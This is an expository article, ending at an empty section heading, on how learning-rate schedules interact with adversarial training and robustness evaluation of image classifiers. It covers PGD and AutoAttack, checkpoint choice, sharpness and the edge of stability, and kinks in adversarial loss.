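# Learning-rate schedules and adversarial robustness

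## Schedules, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

A learning-rate schedule sets how far a neural network's weights move at each point of training. Adversarial robustness is the trained network's ability to keep classifying inputs correctly after an attacker has altered them slightly to fool it. Much of the work connecting the two starts from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020). In its experiments, image classifiers trained to withstand attack became much more robust just after the learning rate first dropped, then lost robustness over the rest of the run. Whether another schedule would have produced a more robust network can depend on which attack researchers use to measure robustness and at which point in training they make the comparison.

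### The learning rate and its schedules

Training starts from random weights and improves them through many small corrections. The loss is a number that is high when the network's predictions are wrong. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, draws a small random batch of examples at each step, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights the opposite way:

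$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss on the batch and η for the learning rate. The gradient gives the direction of each step and η scales its length. If η is too large, the weights overshoot good solutions, and if it is too small, training is slow or settles in a poor solution. Most practical versions add refinements such as momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, but η still scales each new gradient's contribution.

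An epoch is one pass through the training data. Rice and colleagues ran most of their schedule experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. With batches of 128, an epoch takes about 390 weight updates, and their usual run of 200 epochs takes about 78,000. The table gives the learning rate η at epoch t for four of their schedules, and its value at two epochs late in the run.

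| Schedule | Rate at epoch t | Epoch 120 | Epoch 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise decay | 0.1 up to epoch 100, 0.01 up to epoch 150, then 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Linear decay | 0.1 up to epoch 100, 0.1 − 0.09 × (t − 100)/50 up to epoch 150, then 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.01 |
| Cosine decay | 0.05 × (1 + cos(πt/200)) | about 0.035 | about 0.004 |
| One-cycle | 0.2 × t/80 up to epoch 80, then 0.2 × (200 − t)/120 | 0.133 | 0.042 |

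At epoch 120 the one-cycle rate is 13 times the piecewise rate, and at epoch 175 it is about 42 times. The rate falls to 0.01 at epoch 100 with piecewise decay, at 150 with linear decay, at about 159 with cosine decay and only at 194 with the one-cycle schedule. Summed over all 200 epochs, however, the rates for piecewise and cosine decay are nearly equal (10.55 and 10), while the one-cycle total is 20. Piecewise and cosine decay therefore differ mostly in when the large steps happen. Comparing either with this one-cycle schedule also changes how much the weights can move overall, which makes it harder to attribute a difference in results to the shape of the curve. Rice and colleagues also tried a slow staircase that lowers the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs, but it runs for 500 epochs, so the length of training differs too.

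Rice and colleagues took the peak of 0.2 from *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which set the maximum learning rate for each training method as high as it would go without the loss diverging. Both papers call this schedule "cyclic", which can easily mislead newcomers because in the robustness literature the word usually means a single rise and a single fall. Wong and colleagues put the peak halfway through their CIFAR-10 runs, while Rice and colleagues put it two fifths of the way through.

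PyTorch's *lr scheduler* module lists CyclicLR, OneCycleLR and cosine decay with restarts as separate schedules. Apache MXNet's *Advanced Learning Rate Schedules* traces the "1-Cycle" schedule to work by Leslie Smith and Nicholay Topin in 2017. "One-cycle" is the safer name for a schedule with a single rise and fall. A schedule that raises the learning rate again after it has fallen is periodic, and each new rise is a restart.

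### Adversarial examples and training against them

If a classifier assigns an image x to its correct class y, an adversarial example is a valid image z that is within distance ε of x but that the classifier assigns to a different class. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Croce and Hein (2020) give this definition for any measure of distance in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. With this distance, ε is nearly always 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so the attacker may change each red, green or blue value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Some experiments use the ℓ2 distance instead, which limits the total size of the change across the image.

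Networks with ordinary training have almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network that classified 99.2% of handwritten test digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 6.4% under a simple one-step attack that could change each pixel by as much as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

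Their remedy was to change what training minimises. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst version of each image within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the perturbation δ that hurts most, given the current weights. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem. Nobody can solve the inner one exactly for a network of useful size, so in practice a gradient method called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. One update of PGD adversarial training goes like this:

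1. Start δ at a random point, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Shift each entry of δ by a fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts.
4. Clip any entry that has left the range from −ε to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until N steps are complete.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at x + δ, and make an SGD update with learning rate η.

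Rice and colleagues used N = 10 and α = 2/255. Ten steps of this size can move a pixel by 20/255, enough to cross its entire permitted range.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step case. It starts from the unaltered image and takes a single step of full size:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Wong and colleagues measured 25 seconds per epoch for adversarial training with one-step FGSM and 105 seconds with seven-step PGD on the same hardware. They also started FGSM from a random point, which helped a great deal, but one-step training can still end in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to many-step attacks.

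Papers sometimes use "step size" for both α, which controls how far each attack step moves the image, and η, which controls how far each training step moves the weights θ. A learning-rate schedule changes only η, but it affects the attack indirectly because each new perturbation depends on the current weights. A larger step in θ therefore means a bigger change in the examples the network sees next. Ordinary training doesn't have this feedback because its images don't depend on the weights.

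Step 6 also assumes that the gradient at the attacked image is a sound direction for the whole min-max problem. Danskin's theorem guarantees this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged. They justified the method empirically, by showing that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and weak attacks

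Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Checking every perturbation is computationally infeasible, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A stronger attack may find a perturbation that the first one missed.

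The bound can be very loose. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network in several ways, all at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. They also tried a transfer attack, which builds its perturbations on a substitute network and needs no access to the target's weights. With a substitute trained without adversarial examples, accuracy was 86.0%, so someone who ran only this test would have thought the network almost invulnerable.

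More steps do not always fix this. Croce and Hein traced some of the worst failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. They showed this on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, whose robust accuracy fell from 79.67% under an attack using cross-entropy to 40.22% under the full set of attacks. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made plain PGD far more effective. This problem is known as gradient masking. A learning-rate schedule that merely inflated a network's scores could therefore make it look more robust under a plain PGD test without making it any harder to fool.

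### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed sequence of four attacks. Each attack runs only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed, and the network is counted as failing on an image if any attack succeeds.

The sequence opens with a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best perturbation so far. The second attack uses the same procedure with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (a logit is the raw score that the network gives to a class):

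$$\text{DLR loss} = \frac{r - c}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here c is the logit of the correct class and r the highest logit among the other classes, so the loss is negative while the network is right and positive once the attack succeeds. The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits overall. Multiplying every logit by a thousand leaves the ratio unchanged, so inflated confidence gives no protection. AutoAttack uses a version that targets nine chosen wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The last, Square Attack, is a query attack that makes random changes and checks the outputs, up to 5,000 times per image, without using gradients.

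AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so researchers can't overstate their own defence's robustness by tuning the attack badly, whether deliberately or by accident. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models with deterministic outputs. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The drops were fairly small for the two papers whose schedules appear above. The model from Rice and colleagues fell from a reported 58% to 53.4%, and the one from Wong and colleagues from 46.1% to 43.2%. These drops suggest that robust accuracies measured with PGD alone are probably a few points too high. Comparisons between schedules are still valid if the error is about the same for each schedule, which is plausible, but confirming it would require running AutoAttack on all of them.

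AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it further to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack finds noticeably more failures than the gradient-based attacks, since that pattern suggests gradient masking. Their public leaderboard, RobustBench, also excludes some kinds of defence that standard attacks handle badly, such as networks with random components.

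AutoAttack remains the accepted test for ordinary adversarially trained classifiers, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as RobustBench's standard tool. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs a reduced version to save computation, dropping FAB and cutting the number of attack steps from 100 to 40, and its robust accuracies are about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. Sampling error is similar in size, since a robust accuracy near 50% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a standard error of 0.5 points. A half-point difference between schedules in two separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one schedule is better.

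*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust model reaches 75.28% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy is on average 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. A schedule might raise robust accuracy by a point by lowering clean accuracy, so any comparison should include both.

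### Best and final checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Researchers usually report either the best checkpoint, the one with the highest robust accuracy at any time during training, or the final one. In ordinary training the choice rarely matters much, because test performance tends to improve until the end. It matters more in adversarial training because of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls after a certain point while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising.

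Rice, Wong and Kolter's code repository *robust overfitting* (2020) includes epoch-by-epoch logs. In one of them, the learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 60. Robust test accuracy peaks at 52.6% four epochs later, then falls to 48.1% by epoch 109, the last. Clean test accuracy rises from 81.1% to 83.3% over the same period, so someone who tracked only clean accuracy would see no reason to stop training.

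Suppose a second schedule climbed to 51% and stayed there. The first schedule would be 1.6 points ahead if we compared best checkpoints and 2.9 points behind if we compared final ones. Both results would be correct. The best checkpoint shows how robust a network the schedule can produce if someone monitors the run and stops it in time, while the final checkpoint shows how robust the network is if nobody does.

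Comparing two methods can be misleading if only one is evaluated at its best checkpoint. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean against robust accuracy, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, which seemed a clear advance over plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on an early checkpoint, taken soon after the learning rate first dropped. When they also used the best checkpoint for plain PGD training, with the same architecture and attack, it reached 57.7%.

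Picking the best checkpoint also overstates the robustness of noisy runs. While the learning rate is still 0.1, robust test accuracy in the log sometimes moves by two points or more from one epoch to the next, so the highest reading is partly luck. The final checkpoint may instead fall on a bad epoch, so Rice and colleagues averaged the last five epochs. In the log above, this gives 49.2% instead of 48.1%.

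Choosing a checkpoint by its test score uses the test set to make a training decision. To see how much this mattered, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and chose the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. That checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen by test score.

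## Why the learning rate is lowered or cycled: arguments from the loss landscape

Researchers settled on learning-rate schedules for ordinary training years before comparing their effects on robustness, and mostly justified them by describing the loss landscape. Each point on this landscape is a setting of the weights, and its height is the loss. SGD moves roughly downhill, with some random error in each step from the choice of batch. Many of the experiments behind these justifications measured only training speed and accuracy. Such results can show that a schedule works, but they are weak evidence for the landscape explanation, because the schedule could work for some other reason.

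### Lowering the rate: explore, then settle

The standard argument for lowering the learning rate is that large steps early in training move the weights across the landscape and out of poor valleys, and small steps later let them settle near the bottom of a good one.

The part about settling follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the loss near a minimum is ½ax², where x is the distance from the minimum and a is the curvature, and that each gradient has a random error ξ with variance σ². An SGD step then gives

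$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta a)\,x_t - \eta\,\xi_t$$

The first term pulls x towards zero and the second keeps knocking it away. They balance when the average of x² is about ησ²/(2a), which leaves the loss about ησ²/4 above its minimum. With a constant rate, this excess remains however long training lasts. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 makes it ten times smaller.

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules*, derive the same kind of floor but show that it depends on the noise as well as the landscape. If the random error shrinks in proportion to the gradient, as it can when a network is large enough to fit every training example, SGD's steps shrink by themselves and a constant rate works best. SignSGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, still needs decay with the same loss and noise. On a real classification task, they found noise about halfway between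 constant and proportional to the gradient.

The part about exploring is much harder to prove. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves it for functions that, after a suitable rotation, split into a sum of pieces with only a few variables each. At learning rate η, the time SGD needs to climb out of a valley of depth E grows like exp(E/η). To finish within ε of the lowest possible loss in d dimensions, a fixed rate must be no larger than about ε/d, so the climb time grows exponentially with d. A schedule that starts high and then falls gets within ε in a polynomial number of steps, with probability at least 2/3.

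The proof assumes Gaussian noise and a technical condition linking SGD to a continuous-time process. Neural network losses also don't split into small independent pieces. The theorem justifies "explore, then settle" for some landscapes, but it doesn't establish whether image classifiers have such landscapes.

### The river valley

In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) study a schedule popular for language models, which raises the learning rate briefly, holds it constant for most of training and lowers it quickly at the end. The loss stays fairly high during the constant phase and then drops sharply. They offer an explanation in which the weights have no barriers to cross.

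Their proposed landscape is a steep valley with a gently sloping river at the bottom. The simplest example is

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma x^2 - y$$

The river is the line x = 0, and it flows towards larger y. The slope along the river is constant, so every step moves the weights downstream by η. Across the valley, the noise keeps them bouncing between the hillsides at a height proportional to η, as in the calculation above. A high rate therefore makes faster progress downstream, but the bouncing adds loss that hides it. Lowering the rate lets the weights drop to the river, and the progress then shows up in the loss.

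Wen and colleagues tested this picture on a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights. They trained it at a constant rate, saved it after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens (words or word fragments), and computed the loss along the straight line between the two checkpoints. The loss dipped in the middle, as expected if the checkpoints were on opposite hillsides. When they instead lowered the rate over the same stretch of training, the loss fell smoothly along the line from the earlier checkpoint to the later one.

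They suggested that the valley comes from the mixture of predictable and unpredictable words in language. That can't be the whole reason, because *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) reports the same two profiles in a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The classifier did need a longer decay, about 35% of the run, to match cosine decay.

A rival explanation doesn't assume that the loss landscape contains a river. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, noticed that a theoretical bound for SGD on convex (bowl-shaped) functions has nearly the same shape as the loss curve of a large language model. Neural network losses aren't convex, but Belloni and colleagues checked a weaker form of convexity along their training runs and found that it nearly always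 held. The two explanations may well be compatible. Both are about how fast the loss falls, so neither gives much reason to choose between schedules that end at the same loss.

### Raising the rate again

Smith (2015), in *Cyclical Learning Rates for Training Neural Networks*, challenged the assumption that the learning rate should only fall. Following Dauphin and colleagues, he argued that the main obstacle in training is saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. The gradient near a saddle point is tiny, so SGD moves slowly there, and a higher learning rate gets it past faster. His schedule raises and lowers the rate linearly between a lower and an upper bound.

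Smith introduced the range test to choose the bounds. The experimenter trains the network for a few epochs, raising the learning rate steadily from a very low value, and plots accuracy against the rate. The lower bound is the rate at which accuracy starts to rise, and the upper bound is the rate at which the rise slows, becomes ragged or reverses. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the test gave bounds of 0.001 and 0.006.

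With a cycled learning rate, that network reached 81.4% accuracy after 25,000 updates, while the standard settings needed 70,000 to reach the same accuracy. The gains were smaller on stronger networks. Averaged over five runs on CIFAR-10, cycling was more accurate than the best of three ordinary starting rates by 0.3 points for one architecture and 0.4 for another, but less accurate by 0.1 for a third.

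Smith also ran a control to test whether the benefit came only from the falling half of each cycle. The rate fell once from 0.007 to 0.001 and then stayed there, and accuracy after 25,000 updates was only 78.5%. He concluded that the rate has to rise as well as fall. However, the cyclical run also lowered both of its bounds during training, and its rate was at most 0.00005 for the last 3,000 updates, while the control's rate never went below 0.001. Some or all of the 2.9-point gap could come from that lower final rate, which would fit the settling argument. None of these experiments examined saddle points.

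Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, added warm restarts to cosine decay. At the end of each cycle, the learning rate jumps back to its maximum and falls again, while training continues from the current weights. A run with a single cycle is plain cosine decay. They compared schedules with and without restarts on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using a large residual network and a starting rate of 0.05. The accuracies below are medians of five runs.

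| Schedule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise decay | 95.87% | 79.79% |
| Cosine decay, no restart | 96.14% | 80.02% |
| Restart every 50 epochs | 95.83% | 80.01% |
| Restarts after 10, 30, 70 and 150 epochs | 95.97% | 80.42% |

The best schedule on CIFAR-10 had no restarts, while on CIFAR-100 restarts with lengthening cycles improved on cosine decay by 0.4 points. The clearer benefit was speed, since schedules with lengthening cycles reached good accuracy two to four times sooner than piecewise decay. Loshchilov and Hutter explicitly did not claim to have seen restarts help training escape poor local minima, although people often explain restarts that way.

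In *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics*, Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network with restarts, saved the weights just before the restarts at epochs 30, 70 and 150, and computed the training loss along straight lines between them. The loss was much higher in the middle of the lines from epoch 30 to epoch 150 and from epoch 70 to epoch 150 than at either end. A network trained with piecewise decay showed no such barrier between its checkpoints, so restarts do move the weights to regions of the loss landscape that ordinary decay does not reach.

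Gotmare and colleagues questioned the stronger claim that cycling the learning rate helps training escape local minima. They found that the weights at epochs 70 and 150 were not strictly at local minima, did not appear to lie in separate basins, and were connected by a bent path of low loss. They concluded that the usual explanation "might be an oversimplification".

### Super-convergence and large rates as regularisation

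Smith and Topin (2017), in *Super-Convergence*, used a one-cycle schedule that raised the learning rate to as much as 3, roughly ten times the usual maximum. It trained a 56-layer CIFAR-10 network to 92.4% accuracy in 10,000 updates, while piecewise decay peaked at 91.2% after about 80,000. The accuracy gap was larger with only 10,000 training images, where one-cycle training reached 80.6% and piecewise decay 71.4%.

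They attributed this to regularisation, meaning anything that makes a network do better on new data without necessarily fitting the training data better. Their evidence was a range test in which training loss rose and test loss fell as the learning rate increased from about 0.2 to 2. This tests regularisation directly and is fairly convincing for that network. Other regularisation then has to be reduced to compensate for the high learning rate, so their comparisons often changed more than the schedule. A DenseNet, for example, reached 92.8% accuracy in 150 epochs with one-cycle and 92.7% in 400 epochs with piecewise decay, but the one-cycle run also used a hundredth of the weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

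Smith and Topin argued that large rates regularise by finding wide, flat minima. They estimated the curvature of the loss from successive changes in the weights. With a constant rate of 0.1, the estimated loss surface became sharper as training went on, whereas with one cycle it stayed flat until near the end. They did not fully evaluate this method and called it tangential to their main point. They also acknowledged that training must finish with a small rate, which suggests that the final minimum is narrow, and wrote that this "needs to be reconciled" with the aim of finding flat minima.

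### How the learning rate limits sharpness

There is a more exact reason to connect large rates with flat ground. Take the quadratic loss ½ax² again, this time without noise. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by the same factor:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta a x_t = (1 - \eta a)\,x_t$$

The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature means

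$$a < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

If the curvature a is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, and after ten steps x is about 58 times its starting size. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200, and at the same curvature each step multiplies x by 0.75, so it converges smoothly. Lowering the learning rate can therefore make an unstable minimum stable.

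With many weights, the same condition applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The eigenvalues are the curvatures in these directions. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the first to exceed the limit.

Applying 2/η to the schedules that Rice and colleagues used gives the highest stable sharpness at two points in their 200-epoch runs.

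| Schedule | Limit at epoch 120 | Limit at epoch 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise decay | 200 | 2,000 |
| Linear decay | 31 | 200 |
| Cosine decay | 58 | 525 |
| One-cycle | 15 | 48 |

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that networks usually reach the stability limit during training. They trained many architectures with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient on the entire training set. Sharpness rose steadily until it reached about 2/η and then hovered there. The weights oscillated along the sharpest direction, but training didn't diverge as it would on a true quadratic. The loss fluctuated from step to step but fell in the long run.

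In one experiment, they trained at a rate of 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off near 200, then cut the rate to 2/300. Sharpness began rising immediately and stopped near 300, which is strong evidence that the learning rate had been holding it down. The learning rate can keep sharpness far below the level it would otherwise reach. When they approximated training with infinitely small steps on a standard CIFAR-10 network, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228.

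Practical training changes these numbers. Momentum raises the limit, to 3.8/η for the common form with a setting of 0.9. With small batches, sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that it typically stays below the full-batch level. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness also tends to drop at the very end of training, as the network becomes confident. The limits in the table are therefore a better guide to which schedules allow more sharpness than to its actual value. The direction of the effect still seems to hold in practice. Cohen and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which larger steps led SGD to flatter regions, and Belloni and colleagues saw sharpness rise as the rate fell in both their language model and their image classifier.

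This may partly resolve Smith and Topin's puzzle. A large learning rate keeps the weights out of sharp regions for most of training, and the small final rate then lets them settle into a narrower region where they could not have stayed at the large rate. This explanation does not establish whether the final sharpness is harmful.

### Does a flatter minimum generalise better?

The intuition is that test data produce a slightly different loss landscape from training data. If the minimum is wide, a small shift barely raises the loss, but if it is narrow, the same shift could raise it sharply. Some evidence is consistent with this. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) cites a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues in which measures based on sharpness had the strongest correlation with generalisation, but notes that this doesn't establish causation. *Towards Guided Descent*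 (2025) describes experiments by Dremov and colleagues in which a gentle final decay gave language models flatter minima and better generalisation than an abrupt one. In those experiments, the optimiser settings during the decay mattered about as much as its shape.

A serious objection comes from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the input of such a unit by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. So we can multiply all the weights in one layer by α, divide those in the next layer by α, and end up with exactly the same function:

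$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x \cdot \alpha\theta_1)\cdot\frac{\theta_2}{\alpha} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x\cdot\theta_1)\cdot\theta_2$$

With α = 10, however, the curvature becomes 100 times larger along the second layer's weights and 100 times smaller along the first's. Dinh and colleagues proved that a suitable α can make nearly any minimum of such a network arbitrarily sharp. The network still gives the same output for every input, so its accuracy doesn't change.

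One could reply that SGD doesn't rescale layers in practice, or that we should use a measure of sharpness that rescaling doesn't change. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) took the second approach in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. Their measure, adaptive sharpness, is the rise in loss when each weight changes by an amount proportional to its own size, which cancels the effect of α. Across 56 vision transformers trained on the large ImageNet dataset, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. From all their experiments, they concluded that sharpness correlates with training settings such as the learning rate, and that a higher learning rate can accompany better or worse generalisation depending on the task. In several cases, sharper networks did better on images unlike the training data.

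That would explain why earlier studies could find a correlation between flatness and accuracy even if flatness had no effect. If a higher rate lowers sharpness and also happens to improve accuracy, the two will be correlated. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports that lower sharpness accompanied higher accuracy on one dataset but not always on another. On handwritten digits, raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.05 lowered the paper's measure of sharpness from about 73,000 to 168 and raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.5%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy peaked at 80.7% with a rate of 0.01 and fell to 60.9% at 0.1, while sharpness kept falling. These are single runs, but a 20-point drop is too large to be due to chance.

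Flatness is more likely to matter when the weights change after training, as in fine-tuning, than in an adversarial attack, which changes only the input. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that language models trained with a higher peak rate, or with a shorter final decay, forgot less of their original training when fine-tuned on computer code, even when the higher rate made the original model slightly worse. A flat region around the original weights should help because fine-tuning moves the weights away from them.

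### What this would mean for robustness

All of these landscape arguments were made for ordinary training, not for an adversarial loss. If they carried over, they would lead to different predictions.

The settling argument, with or without a river, implies that adversarial loss on the training images should fall quickly after each cut in the learning rate. Robust test accuracy would probably jump too, as it did for Rice and colleagues just after the first cut. But settling can't explain robust overfitting, the later decline in robust test accuracy.

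The flatness argument gives a reason to expect a smaller gap between the best and final checkpoints under the one-cycle schedule than under piecewise decay. Piecewise decay raises the sharpness limit from 20 to 200 in a single step at epoch 100, while one-cycle keeps it below 200 until epoch 194. If sharpness causes robust overfitting, the overfitting should start early under piecewise decay and late under one-cycle. The regularisation argument supports the same prediction, though perhaps less strongly than Smith and Topin's results suggest. Their peak rate of 3 was 15 times Rice and colleagues' peak, but their batches were also about eight times larger. Since the noise in SGD depends roughly on the rate divided by the batch size, their noise was closer to twice as large.

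The barriers that Gotmare and colleagues found suggest that networks saved before successive restarts should differ from one another, which could make combining them useful. The barriers give little reason to expect the last network to be more robust than one trained with a single decay.

There are two reasons to be cautious about any of these predictions. First, Dinh and colleagues' rescaling leaves the network's answer to every input unchanged, including attacked ones, so two networks can have identical robust accuracy and very different sharpness, at least as the Hessian measures it. Second, the 2/η calculation assumes a fixed, smooth landscape. In adversarial training, the perturbations change with the weights, and the loss after maximising over them can have kinks where the worst perturbation switches from one to another. The curvature isn't defined at a kink, so there may be no number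 to compare with 2/η.

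## Theory: how step size acts on an adversarial loss

Most convergence results for gradient descent assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the gradient only slightly. The kinks in an adversarial loss can break this assumption even when the network's ordinary loss satisfies it.

### Worst-case inputs that jump

Suppose the gradient of the ordinary loss changes by at most β times the distance the weights move. Gradient descent with any learning rate below 2/β then lowers the loss at every step where the gradient isn't zero. In adversarial training, however, a tiny change in the weights can make a completely different input the worst one within the perturbation budget, and the gradient then changes abruptly.

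Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, put a limit on the size of this change. Let M be the most that the weight gradient can change per unit of change in the input. Their Proposition 2 gives, for the adversarial loss with budget ε,

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le \beta\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon M$$

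In the proof, the first term comes from changing the weights while the input stays fixed. The second term, 2εM, comes from switching from the worst input for θ₁ to the worst input for θ₂. Both inputs are within ε of the same image, so they are at most 2ε apart. As θ₂ approaches θ₁, the first term goes to zero but the second doesn't, so the slope of the loss can jump even though the loss is continuous. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering. Networks with rectified linear units have some jumps in slope even in ordinary training, and the 2εM term is in addition to those.

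The extra term changes what a small learning rate can achieve. For a step of plain gradient descent with gradient g, the inequality implies

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta-\eta g) \le L_\varepsilon(\theta) - \eta\left(1-\frac{\beta\eta}{2}\right)\|g\|^2 + 2\varepsilon M\,\eta\,\|g\|$$

Lowering η makes the curvature penalty βη/2 negligible, but the last term shrinks only in proportion to the progress term. The inequality therefore guarantees a lower loss only while the gradient is longer than 2εM, however low the fixed rate is.

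### A worked example with one weight

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has a single weight θ, a single input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The attacker can move x anywhere between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Raising x does the most damage if θ is positive, and lowering it does the most damage if θ is negative, so the adversarial loss is

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = \log\big(1+\exp(\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|)\big)$$

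At θ = 0, its slope jumps from (1 − ε)/2 on the left to (1 + ε)/2 on the right. The jump is ε, which equals 2εM because M = ½ there.

With a budget of 0.6, the slopes to the left and right of zero are 0.2 and 0.8. Both are positive, so gradient descent passes through the kink at zero and continues left. With a budget of 1.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, so the loss rises in both directions and zero is the minimum.

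Suppose we run gradient descent on this second loss at a constant rate of 0.1, with no random noise. From just right of zero, one step moves the weight about 0.11 to the left. The slope there is only −0.1, so the weight moves back by about 0.01 per step, crosses zero after about eleven steps and jumps again, repeating this cycle without settling. Cutting the rate to 0.01 gives the same cycle at a tenth of the size, with a jump of about 0.011, and the largest excess loss also falls tenfold, from about 0.011 to 0.0011. The gradient doesn't shrink with the rate and is still close to −0.1 or 1.1 at every step.

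Here the kink alone makes decay necessary, whereas on a smooth quadratic loss without noise, any constant rate below the stability limit reaches the minimum. The kink can also distort measurements of curvature. For the same loss function, dividing the change in gradient across the jump by the distance travelled gives about 11 at the higher rate and 109 at the lower one. If curvature estimated this way rises after a rate cut, the weights have not necessarily moved somewhere sharper.

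The example is extreme because a budget of 1.2 lets the attacker reverse the sign of the input, so no weight can resist the attack and the best model ignores its input. Liu and colleagues prove something similar for linear classifiers: with a large enough budget, setting all the weights to zero is optimal. At the usual budgets, a network can do far better than a model that ignores its input. The kinks are probably also at different weights for different images, which would make the average loss smoother than the loss on any one image.

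### Gradients that do not shrink

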